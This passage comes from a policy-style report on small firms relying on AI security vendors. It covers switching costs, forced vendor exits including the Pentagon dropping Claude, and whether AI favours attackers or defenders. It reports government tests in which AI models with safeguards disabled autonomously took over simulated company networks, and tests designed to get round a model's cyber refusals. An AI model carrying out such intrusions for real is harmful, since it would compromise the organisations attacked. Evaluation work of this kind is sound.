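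An eighth insurer, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million, and United sued it in July 2026. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that Homesite has told the court that third parties had already fully compensated the airline. An insured buyer may thus avoid a dispute with its vendor but end up in one with its insurer, over the wording of a policy instead of the contents of a log. Insurance also does not change how the AI behaves, unless insurers start charging more to customers of products that miss attacks. They are well placed to do this because they can see which products their claimants were using.

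Lawyers can help with contract terms, ideally before the firm signs. After an incident, they are worth paying only if the likely award exceeds their fees, and an award capped at £1,800 would not. A trade association could spread the cost of one test case across many firms if they all had the same contract and a similar complaint.

Investigators can supply the missing expertise, since they can read logs and explain them to a court, but their findings may not stay private. In litigation over a breach at the data storage company Snowflake, a judge ordered one of its customers, Ticketmaster, to hand over material about its own investigation, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. An investigator hired by the firm of thirty might find that the office manager had dismissed a warning in March, and the vendor would want to see that finding.

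A firm can hire all these people after the theft, but none of them can recover a log that no longer exists. The office manager would therefore do well to have someone set up a separate copy of the firm's sign-in records that the vendor cannot alter, and to keep it for at least a year. This should cost little for thirty people, and nobody at the firm would need to understand the records until there was something to dispute.

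## Replacing the system: switching costs and what happened when buyers had to leave

The office manager could take the firm's £1,800 a year elsewhere instead of pursuing the vendor over the stolen £40,000. Premise 4 is that she can't, because nobody at the firm can compare the product with its rivals or tell whether a new one works. Economic theory helps separate the cost of moving from the difficulty of choosing. There is also some evidence from customers who had to leave a supplier.

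### What a vendor can charge a customer who is slow to leave

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to a buyer's wish for its successive purchases to work together. Such a buyer leaves its supplier only if the gain is larger than the cost of moving:

(V_new − P_new) − (V_old − P_old) > S

V is the value of the protection, P is the price and S is the switching cost, all over the same period. Rearranging this gives the highest price at which the old vendor keeps the customer:

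P_old = P_new + (V_old − V_new) + S

If the two products are equally good, the old vendor can therefore charge up to S more than its rival.

Switching costs don't necessarily make the customer poorer overall. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, describe vendors using introductory offers and price wars to compete for customers they can later charge more. Suppose serving a customer costs any vendor £1,500 a year and moving costs the customer £400. In the second year, the vendor can charge £1,900. But vendors that expect this will compete for new customers until the first year costs only £1,100. The customer pays £3,000 over the two years, the same as it would have paid with no switching costs. An AI feature that arrives free in a software update may be an offer of this kind.

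The customer does lose if it fails to foresee the second price, or if a better product appears after it has signed. In this example, a newcomer whose product was worth £300 more would not win the customer, because moving costs £400. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can sometimes replace ordinary competition, but point out that lock-in keeps buyers from responding when one supplier becomes more efficient than another.

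A vendor with a single list price can't easily charge captive customers more than new ones, which gives the thirty-person firm some protection. But the vendor could still take advantage of captive customers by letting quality slip, which the office manager would be less likely to notice than a price rise.

### Two firms that want to move

Replacing a security system generally involves moving the data, rewriting the detection rules, running the old and new systems side by side, judging the alternatives, and risking a missed attack during the change. The burden of each varies a lot between buyers.

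In one invented case, a company with 2,000 staff has a security team of ten and pays £160,000 a year for a system to which it has added 400 rules. An analyst on £55,000 a year costs about £250 a working day and would need half a day to rewrite and test each rule. In a second invented case, a firm with 30 staff pays £1,800 a year for a product whose settings it has never changed. It would have to pay an outside tester £3,000 per product to try its present one and one rival.

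| | Company of 2,000 | Firm of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data and installing | £15,000 | £400 |
| Rewriting rules | £50,000 | £0 |
| Running both systems | £40,000 (three months) | £150 (one month) |
| Judging the alternatives | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| Total | £115,000 | £6,550 |
| Total as a share of the yearly price | 72% | 364% |
| Total without the judging | £105,000 | £550 |

The thirty-person firm can switch for £550 if it doesn't evaluate the alternatives. That is less than a third of its yearly bill, while the larger company would pay about two thirds of its own. Once the cost of evaluation is included, switching costs the small firm more than the larger company relative to their yearly bills. Evaluation makes up 92% of the small firm's switching cost and 9% of the larger company's, because testing a product costs much the same however few people it protects.

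The firm of thirty may even be sensible not to test whether a rival is better. Suppose it thinks a rival is equally likely to save it £1,000 a year or to cost it £1,000 a year in extra losses. On average it expects no gain, so it stays, even though moving would cost only £550. If a test showed that the rival was better, the firm would move and gain £3,000 over three years, less the £550. There is an even chance of this, so the test is worth £1,225 to the firm, about a fifth of its price.

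The larger company faces the same uncertainty with more at stake. If the rival might be £100,000 a year better or worse, a test is worth £97,500 by the same calculation. The company's own team can run one for £10,000, so it clearly should.

A hundred small firms could share a £6,000 test for £60 each. A shared test would suit them better than large companies, because firms that run the vendor's defaults have nearly the same system, so a result for one is a fair guide to the others. The 2,000-person company would learn less from a shared test, since nobody else has its 400 rules.

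The table leaves out the risk during the change, which is hard to price. If 2% of the company's rewritten rules fail, eight rules will never raise an alert, and the company may assume there was nothing to detect. The thirty-person firm has no rules to rewrite, but if a thief is already reading the clerk's email when the new system starts learning her habits, the system may treat the thief's sign-ins as normal.

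### Having a team doesn't mean customising the AI

Some buyers with security staff also use AI tools without customising them. Crowley (2025) reports in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that 42% of security operations centres (SOCs) use AI and machine-learning tools "out of the box", with no customisation. Most respondents were security analysts, administrators or managers, so these organisations have staff. For the AI tool, many of them are in the same technical position as the firm of thirty and could probably replace it without much rewriting.

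Replacing everything could still be expensive for them. The figure covers only AI tools, and an organisation may have left its AI tools unchanged while adding hundreds of rules to its SIEM, the central store for its logs. The share that put all their incoming data into a SIEM, often with no plan for getting it out again, also happens to be 42%. Expertise can also become tied to a type of product. Asked which technology skill they look for when hiring, 43% of respondents named SIEMs, more than twice the share for any other answer.

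The survey offers slight evidence that lock-in to the AI tools themselves is still weak. AI and machine learning ranked last for satisfaction, and generative language tools scored only 2 out of 4, although many teams used them. Crowley blames the poor scores on tools that arrive without a clear owner, enough budget or a plan for fitting them into daily work. About 40% of respondents used AI outside any defined workflow. Some customers who keep a product they dislike might be locked in, but a tool that isn't built into daily work is fairly easy to drop. As teams integrate their AI properly, they will probably like it more and find it harder to replace.

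Elastic, which sells a SIEM, sponsored the survey. The survey dates from July 2025, before AI agents that carry out whole investigations were widespread, so the share of teams with customised AI may well have grown since.

### What portable formats carry over

Two open formats are meant to make switching vendors easier. Sigma is a format for detection rules, in which an engineer describes suspicious behaviour once, such as a mailbox newly set to forward mail outside the company, and a converter translates the description into a particular product's query language. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, sets common names for the fields in a log. Without it, one product may store the address a user signed in from as "source IP" and another as "client address", and a rule written for the first will match nothing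 in the second's logs.

| What the buyer has | Whether it moves |
|---|---|
| Old sign-in logs | Yes, if the buyer kept a copy and the new product can import it |
| A rule about forwarded mail | Mostly, after someone checks the field names and tests it |
| Known exceptions, such as the clerk's visits to her mother | Only if someone wrote them down |
| Automatic responses, such as isolating a laptop | Usually needs rebuilding, because each product has its own commands |
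| Analysts' past verdicts on alerts | As records, though the new system may not learn from them |
| A model tuned on the buyer's data | Generally no |

The last row matters most for AI. Another product can apply a buyer's rules, but it can't use a tuned model, whose numbers work only inside the system that produced them. The vendor may also regard the model as its own property. The buyer can still take the data the model learned from. If the firm of thirty has a year of its own sign-in logs, a new system might build its profile of the clerk in a day instead of a month. This gives the firm another reason to keep the separate copy of its records that would help in a dispute.

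Language models can now do much of the rule translation, which should reduce the £50,000 in the table. Someone still has to stage the behaviour each rule is supposed to catch and see whether an alert appears. A buyer that has only ever used the defaults saves nothing by using Sigma, because it has no rules of its own to translate.

### Three security products that customers had to leave

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software, saying the Russian government could exploit it. New sales had to stop in July and updates on 29 September, so existing customers had just over three months to replace it. Without updates, antivirus software soon becomes much less useful because it can't recognise new threats.

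Most people who used Kaspersky at home had no security staff, and they turned out not to need any to switch. Kaspersky arranged for its US consumer customers to move to UltraAV, a little-known product from another company. In September many of them found that Kaspersky's software had uninstalled itself and UltraAV had taken its place. The change took almost no effort from customers and was meant to avoid any gap in protection. But Kaspersky had picked the replacement, and some customers were alarmed to find software they had never chosen. This is the forced exit closest to what the firm of thirty would face, and it fits the two-firm example well because the move was easy and the customers had little say in where they went.

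Customers of IBM's QRadar, a security information and event management (SIEM) system, had more to move. In May 2024, IBM agreed to sell the cloud version to Palo Alto Networks, which sells a competing product called Cortex XSIAM. The sale closed about three and a half months later for roughly $500 million. Palo Alto Networks offered eligible customers free help migrating to XSIAM, while IBM continued to support the version that customers run on their own machines.

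An organisation with a SIEM normally has a team or a managed provider to run it, so these customers could judge the offer. They also had to rewrite their rules, because the two products use different query languages. Free migration covers part of that work, but only for customers who move to the new owner's preferred product, so it lowers S in the formula only for that destination. There seems to be no independent data on how many customers accepted, how long they took or whether they missed attacks during the move.

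Skybox Security closed without notice on 24 February 2025 and laid off its roughly 300 employees. A competitor, Tufin, bought its technology and offered customers a way to move to Tufin's own product. Skybox's software mapped firewalls and weak points in large networks, so its customers were mostly big organisations with specialists. The software did not block attacks, and installed copies could presumably keep running for a while, but without support or information about new vulnerabilities. A firm that lost its only tool for detecting attacks in this way would have been much more exposed.

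### The Pentagon's departure from Anthropic

The best-documented forced exit involved a general AI model, not a security product. The US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks, mainly to summarise and analyse information. Anthropic's terms barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump told government agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

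A Pentagon memo of 6 March ordered military leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That put the deadline at the start of September.

The Pentagon quickly found a new supplier. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on those networks, described swapping one model for another as simple. The rest of the work was slow, because staff had to disconnect Claude from each system in turn and the replacement needed security approval before it could be installed on the networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

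The timetable slipped, but not by much:

- On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the tools in use for operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).
- On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, put the move off classified systems at about 90% complete. Palantir's Maven, a data platform for military intelligence, had switched months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).
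- By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC story summarised by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The summary blames the delay on Claude's presence in several systems. It calls the delay about two months, although the dates it gives imply a little over one.

The Pentagon therefore took about seven months from the memo to complete its exit. It had its own AI office, large contractors and three alternative suppliers in Google, OpenAI and xAI. Smaller organisations started faster. Capital Brief reported in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that ten defence start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude within days. These firms presumably had engineers and did not have to wait for approvals as the Pentagon did.

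It is harder to say what the Pentagon lost. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and so had good reason to present the change as a success. Another official, speaking anonymously to Vincent, said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models either. No published figure gives the cost of the exit, and nothing suggests that it left a gap in cyber defence, which was not Claude's main use there.

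Kahn also worried about the habits people form with a model. After months of use, they know which of its answers need a second look, and when it is replaced they will keep checking for its mistakes for a while, even though the new model makes different ones. She expected slightly more automation bias early on, and thought the most skilled users would have the hardest time because they had built the most customised workflows. In a security team, this would make analysts more likely to miss attacks just after a change of vendor. The office manager in the firm of thirty never knew the old system's weaknesses, so she has no such habits to unlearn.

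Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading supplier can change every month. The Pentagon now uses several models.

The law remains unsettled. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the administration had illegally punished the company for its speech, and permanently barred it from enforcing measures that cut Anthropic off from the federal government (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). During the case, officials conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor into Claude once it was running on a national security system (Deutscher, 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*).

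On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute. By two votes to one, it let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and excluding it from defence work, because the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter the model to stop it performing some functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one.

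The timing of these rulings matters more to a buyer than the rulings themselves. The Pentagon had nearly finished leaving the supplier by the time the appeals court ruled. A contractor that waited for the courts would have spent seven months not knowing whether it could keep its supplier.

| | Kaspersky | QRadar cloud | Skybox | Anthropic at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving | Government ban | Sale to a competitor | Closure | Government order |
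| Notice | About three months | About three and a half months before the sale closed | None | 180 days |
| Buyers' own staff | Mostly none (home users) | Usually a team or a provider | Usually specialists | AI office and contractors |
| Who proposed the replacement | The old vendor | The new owner | A competitor | The buyer |

None of these cases provides good evidence that the change let attackers through. That is only mildly reassuring, since nobody seems to have looked systematically.

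### Taking the work back in-house

A buyer could also replace its vendor with its own staff. Large companies have done this with outsourced IT. JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year contract with IBM in 2002, worth about $5 billion. It cancelled the contract less than two years later, after merging with Bank One, which preferred to run its own technology. The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's ended its contract with Accenture early, in 2005.

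In both cases, much of the expertise came back with the work. About 4,000 people moved from IBM to JPMorgan, many of whom had worked for the bank before, and about 470 moved from Accenture to Sainsbury's. These examples show that outsourcing need not be permanent, at least for a company large enough to have thousands of people working on its account. They may also be unusually successful, because a company that found it couldn't take its IT back would have had little reason to announce it.

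A small customer that leaves a managed security provider gets none of the provider's staff. British employment law can transfer staff to a customer that takes a service in-house, but only if they belong to a group organised mainly to serve that customer, which excludes an analyst who handles alerts for a hundred firms.

Many organisations keep part of the work in-house from the start, which should make it easier to take back the rest. Among respondents to Crowley's survey whose SOC covered monitoring and detection, 62% did it in-house, 30% shared it with an outside provider and 9% outsourced it completely. The survey also suggests ten full-time staff as a starting point for planning a SOC. At £55,000 each, that is £550,000 a year, or over £18,000 per person in the firm of thirty. The growing company of 150 can realistically move the work in-house only if it starts with one specialist and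 leaves night cover to a provider.

### What the EU Data Act changes

The EU's Data Act aims to reduce switching costs. Its switching rules, which have applied since September 2025, cover cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. They almost certainly cover a cloud SIEM. It is less clear whether they cover software installed on laptops, and a managed provider's human analysts are not a cloud service.

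Under the Act, a customer has to give no more than two months' notice to start leaving. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move and leave the customer's data available for at least 30 days afterwards. Providers may charge only what the switch costs them, and nothing from 12 January 2027.

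These rules help the company of 2,000 more than the firm of thirty. They cover data that the customer supplied or generated by using the service, but they let providers hold back anything protected as intellectual property or a trade secret, which probably includes a tuned model. The customer must still rewrite its own rules in the new product's language and pay to run both systems for three months. In the two-firm example, the Act would remove part of the £15,000 for moving data and very little of the £6,550. It also doesn't help buyers find out which product is better. The clerk's employer may not be able to use the Act anyway, because it is British.

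In November 2025, two months after the rules took effect, the European Commission proposed relaxing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would exempt older contracts from most of the switching duties if the provider had largely adapted the service to one customer or was a smaller company. It would also let some providers charge proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The exemption for adapted services would weaken protection for the customers who need it most, because heavily adapted services are the hardest to leave.

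### Where the lock-in comes from

For organisations with a security team, most of the lock-in comes from the product and the rules, automatic responses and habits they have built around it. These accumulate, so leaving becomes more expensive each year. This delayed the Pentagon, and it is probably why some customers stayed with CrowdStrike after its outage. Such organisations can be locked in even when they know a rival is better.

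Market concentration seems to matter less so far. There are many security vendors, and even the Pentagon, which had only a handful of advanced AI models to choose from, had a replacement contract within hours. Concentration would matter more if the remaining vendors all relied on one model, or if access to the strongest models were restricted. Bundling is a more immediate problem for small buyers. If the thirty-person firm gets its AI as part of its email subscription, it can't stop paying for the old product without moving its email, so a rival product has to be worth paying for on top of that subscription.

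Having no security staff makes switching cheaper for the firm of thirty, because nobody has customised anything, but it also removes most of the reason to switch, because nobody can tell whether the firm would gain. Premise 4 is therefore wrong if it means that such a firm can't leave its vendor. If the vendor closed tomorrow, the firm could have another product running within days, as Kaspersky's home customers did without choosing one. The premise is right that the firm can't choose well on its own. A shared test at £60 a firm would help more with that than any rule on exporting data.

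## Does AI favour attackers or defenders, and does that depend on staff?

The firm of thirty could use a shared test to learn which product is best, but not whether even that product is worth depending on. That depends on what attackers would do to the firm without it (the comparison in Premise 6), and AI is changing what attackers can do. Researchers discuss this as the offence–defence balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them.

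### What the balance depends on

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war, where scholars used it to judge how likely states were to attack each other. On land, a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Scholars disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in cyber security, though many people believe they do. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single balance exists, because the term can refer to money, damage, influence or even the inconvenience of remembering many passwords. Even money is hard to measure. In an earlier study that Lohn co-wrote, estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differed by a factor of a million. Lohn thinks it more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than whom the balance favours now.

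Rebecca Slayton argued in a 2017 article, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, that the balance exists between a particular attacker and a particular defender, and is not a property of technology itself. It depends on what each side stands to gain and has to spend. Costs depend largely on people's skills and on how well their organisations manage complicated technology. Slayton's main example was Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. People often cite it as proof that attacking is cheap, but Slayton estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than defence cost Iran. On this view, the same AI product could shift the balance in a bank's favour but do little for a firm of thirty people.

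Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked a different question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019): what happens when both sides invest more? They argued that growing investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. Software flaws are one of their examples. In a simplified version, a set of programs has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share *p* of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have not found and fixed:

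usable flaws = 1,000 × p × (1 − p)

If a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of them, attackers can use 90. If each side finds half, attackers can use 250. If each finds 90%, the number falls back to 90, because defenders have already fixed most of the flaws that attackers find.

This assumes that everyone installs every fix. If an organisation installs only a share *u* of them, the last term becomes (1 − *up*), and the result can be very different:

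| Share of flaws each side finds | All fixes installed | 90% installed | Half installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 91 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 171 | 495 |

An organisation that installs half of the fixes or fewer never reaches the point where the balance turns in its favour. Whether it benefits from the reversal that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe therefore depends on how well it is organised, as Slayton argues. Good organisation doesn't always require security staff. The firm of thirty can turn on automatic updates and probably come close to the middle column, but a hospital with old scanners may need specialists to test each update before installing it.

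Defenders are finding more flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, so we can't tell from these counts which row of the table applies.

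### Which advantages a firm without staff can use

Lohn collected nine arguments that the balance favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. The defenders' advantages look weaker for an organisation with nobody to use them.

| Defenders' advantage | What it is worth to the firm of thirty |
|---|---|
| They design the network that attackers must cross | Little, since the firm mostly keeps vendors' default settings |
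| They can recover from damage | A lot, if the firm has backups and has practised restoring them |
| They can watch their own network | Something, but only through the vendor's product |
| They can put resources of their own in place | Little, because the firm has few |
| Attackers must get through every layer | Something, though the firm has few layers |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Something, because vendors pass on what they learn from other customers |
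| Attacks take time | Nothing, unless a person or a product notices meanwhile |
| Attacks risk escalation | Little, since this mainly restrains states |
| Attackers are acting illegitimately | Something, since banks and the police will help the firm |

Attackers, however, choose their targets, goals and timing, and need only one success. In the 3:12 sign-in, the attacker took advantage of the timing. Lohn also lists defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy as disadvantages. The firm of thirty has less trouble with bureaucracy than a large company, because its owner can approve a change in a minute.

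Deskilling would weaken the advantages that depend on interpretation. A team whose analysts have forgotten how to read logs can still collect them, but it can no longer watch its own network without help or make good use of the hours an attack takes. The firm of thirty never had these advantages and can only get them from another organisation. Lohn points out that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organisations.

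Lohn concludes that cyber security is too varied for a single answer on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and lists 44 ways in which AI is likely to affect it. Two more specific claims matter for dependence on vendors. The speed claim is that attacks are now too fast for human defenders, so organisations need AI no matter how dependent it makes them. The basics claim is that AI most helps organisations that already do ordinary security well.

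In *SoK*, a review of the risks AI brings to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) make machine-speed detection a priority against attackers who use AI. They also treat an organisation's capacity to respond, including its workforce, as central to its security, because slow or clumsy responses make every other kind of risk worse. Their framework organises existing research and does not measure the effect of either faster detection or response capacity.

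### How quickly attackers have gained

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". At first the evidence was mixed. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

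Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers were combining ready-made software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The half of the forecast about attackers therefore began to come true within about five months.

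The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well models can attack simulated company networks. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over such a network from start to finish. The network was small and weakly defended, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts at a task that AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security controls, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

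AISI had removed several obstacles that a real attacker might face. It tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that some Windows protections were off, the software lacked recent fixes, and a network setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network also lacked the careless users and forgotten old systems that make many real companies easier to attack. AISI thought a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results further.

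The network also used no cloud services, whereas the clerk's email at the firm of thirty runs on one. The firm therefore can't use AISI's result to estimate how likely an AI agent would be to get into her account.

### Whether people are too slow

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's network and cost $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These times are short for such a task, but they leave people time to respond. The defenders at the water utility that CISA tested needed at most 20 minutes to isolate a computer. CISA's testers were human, and an AI may carry out some steps of an attack faster, but an alert team would have had most of a day to notice the attack on AISI's network.

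For the firm of thirty, by contrast, an empty office is a bigger problem than slow staff. If the office closes at half past five and opens at nine, it is empty for fifteen and a half hours, just long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, would need a weekend. An AI product could cover the night, but so could a managed provider with human analysts on duty. Human analysts may not always be fast enough, though. The median time fell by nearly two thirds between the two models, and a few more improvements of that size would leave even an alert team with very little time.

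AISI's network had automated endpoint protection, but no SOC and no response by people or AI. This is close to a firm that has bought a product and left it alone, and the protection did not stop any of the completed runs. An AI product that isolated computers by itself might have done better. Testing the speed claim would require pitting the same attackers against human defenders, AI defenders and a combination of the two. If people stopped as many attacks as AI did, a buyer could avoid dependence on AI by paying for people, at least while attacks take hours.

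Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said defenders can't simply match attackers' use of AI because an attacker's software gets a clear signal when an attempt has worked, while a defender's often doesn't. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can cut off the systems it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Martin reports Chismon's view that some directors would consider a botched response that took down their systems about as bad as an attack, though they would have someone to blame for it.

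Chismon's NCSC post suggests judging whether an action is safe to automate by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ending the clerk's email session at 3:12 does well on nearly all of these, because it affects one person, who is probably asleep and can sign in again with her phone in the morning. Blocking the whole office's connection to its bank would do badly. So the speed claim is a good reason for the firm to let AI take small, reversible steps at night, but a much weaker reason to give it control of everything.

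Chismon also warned that automated defence was not yet ready to be relied on, and said organisations should keep improving their security "the traditional way". The NCSC is itself building such a defence for government networks and critical infrastructure, so the warning did not come from an opponent of the idea.

### What the basics are worth

The NCSC's November findings support that advice. It had not seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses, and good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI had mainly made the search for weaknesses easier and more thorough. A forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now take minutes to find.

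"Nearly all" refers to attacks the NCSC had seen, and it is more likely to see attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC described current AI attacks as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that later ones might be stealthier. If some already are, they would be missing from its figures, and the share of attacks that good practice could prevent might be lower.

The finding also leaves open who can carry out good practice. About half of British businesses have a gap in basic security skills, but the basics mostly take occasional work. A contractor could turn on automatic updates, require a second check for every sign-in, delete old accounts and set up backups in a few days, then come back once a year. Monitoring, by contrast, requires someone to read alerts every night. A firm without security staff can therefore buy the basics more easily than human monitoring, so AI is more useful to it for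 monitoring.

After the AISI result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This may be easier for a small firm that uses ordinary cloud software than for a large company, because the cloud provider installs many of the fixes.

Good basics leave less for AI to do, which is a problem for the basics claim. Suppose 100 attacks reach each of two firms. Good basics stop 95 at the first, and poor basics stop 50 at the second. Both firms then buy an AI product that stops half of the remaining attacks, which is two or three at the first firm and 25 at the second. The first firm is still much safer, but the second gained ten times as much from the AI.

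The well-run firm would gain more from AI only if the product caught fewer than one in twenty of the attacks that got past the poorly run firm's basics. That could happen, for instance, if the poorly run firm had switched off the logs the product needs or sent its alerts to an inbox that nobody opened. Otherwise, the basics claim is probably wrong that well-run organisations gain most from the product, though it is right that they are the ones that end up safe.

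The same figures show how the basics reduce dependence. Better basics would stop another 45 attacks at the second firm, while the AI would stop 25. If the vendor disappeared, a firm with good basics would face two or three extra successful attacks instead of 25. In Emerson's terms, the firm wants less of what the vendor provides, so the vendor has less power over it.

CISA's two tests suggest that staff can't make up for weak basic security either. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the testers eventually took control of the whole Windows network at both organisations, including the utility whose team had detected them quickly. But the utility's team caught them again as they approached the systems that control its equipment.

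None of this evidence measures how much defensive AI helps a small organisation. AISI tested attackers, and the large gains in Bono's phishing trial came from professional analysts. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that the British government has begun testing advanced models in its own cyber defence because simulated environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. But a central team that includes the NCSC leads that work, so it won't show what happens when nobody knows how to run the model. A better study would take two hundred similar small firms, give an AI product to a random half, and stage the same attacks on all of them. Insurers could make a rougher comparison using claims from small customers with and without such products.

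### Who gets the strongest models

A buyer without security staff also depends on which models its vendor can use. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems. By June, Chatham House counted 12 named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed ones. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered "trusted access" to defenders whose identity it had verified.

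Firms outside these schemes also benefited from them. Tuncdogan's commentary for RUSI reports that Mythos helped to identify 271 flaws in the web browser Firefox. Once Firefox's makers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it. Tuncdogan also cites older research by the think tank RAND, which found that secret ways to exploit unknown flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years, so finding flaws early could prevent a good deal of harm. Software that only one country or company uses, such as a national tax system, doesn't benefit in this way unless its owner can get access to this kind of AI or find someone who has it.

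OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra to the public, though with safeguards that AISI turned off for its test. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests designed to get round its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so some firms can get less help from it than others. This probably makes no difference to the office manager who wants to know whether a sign-in is suspicious, but it could matter to the tester she hires, whose legitimate requests may look much like a criminal's.

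Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another way to get AI cyber capabilities. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, and by 2026 the gap had narrowed. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the gap at about four months. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

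A shorter gap between closed and open models makes a vendor easier to replace, because a rival could build on an open model that is only slightly worse. Attackers could also use that model, without safeguards that depend on controlling access. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. The thirty-person firm can prepare only by installing what its vendors send.

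### Countries that depend on someone else's model

National governments, like firms, risk depending on their vendors. Chatham House warned in June that most governments, central banks and other organisations could come to depend on American companies for their cyber security. A country could align itself with the US or China and offer public data or energy in return for access. Chatham House prefers that the countries left out coordinate with each other. They already have a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, and could use it to share warnings, send help across borders and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. This is Emerson's remedy of combining with others who are equally weak. The bloc would have some bargaining power because AI companies want customers to trust them.

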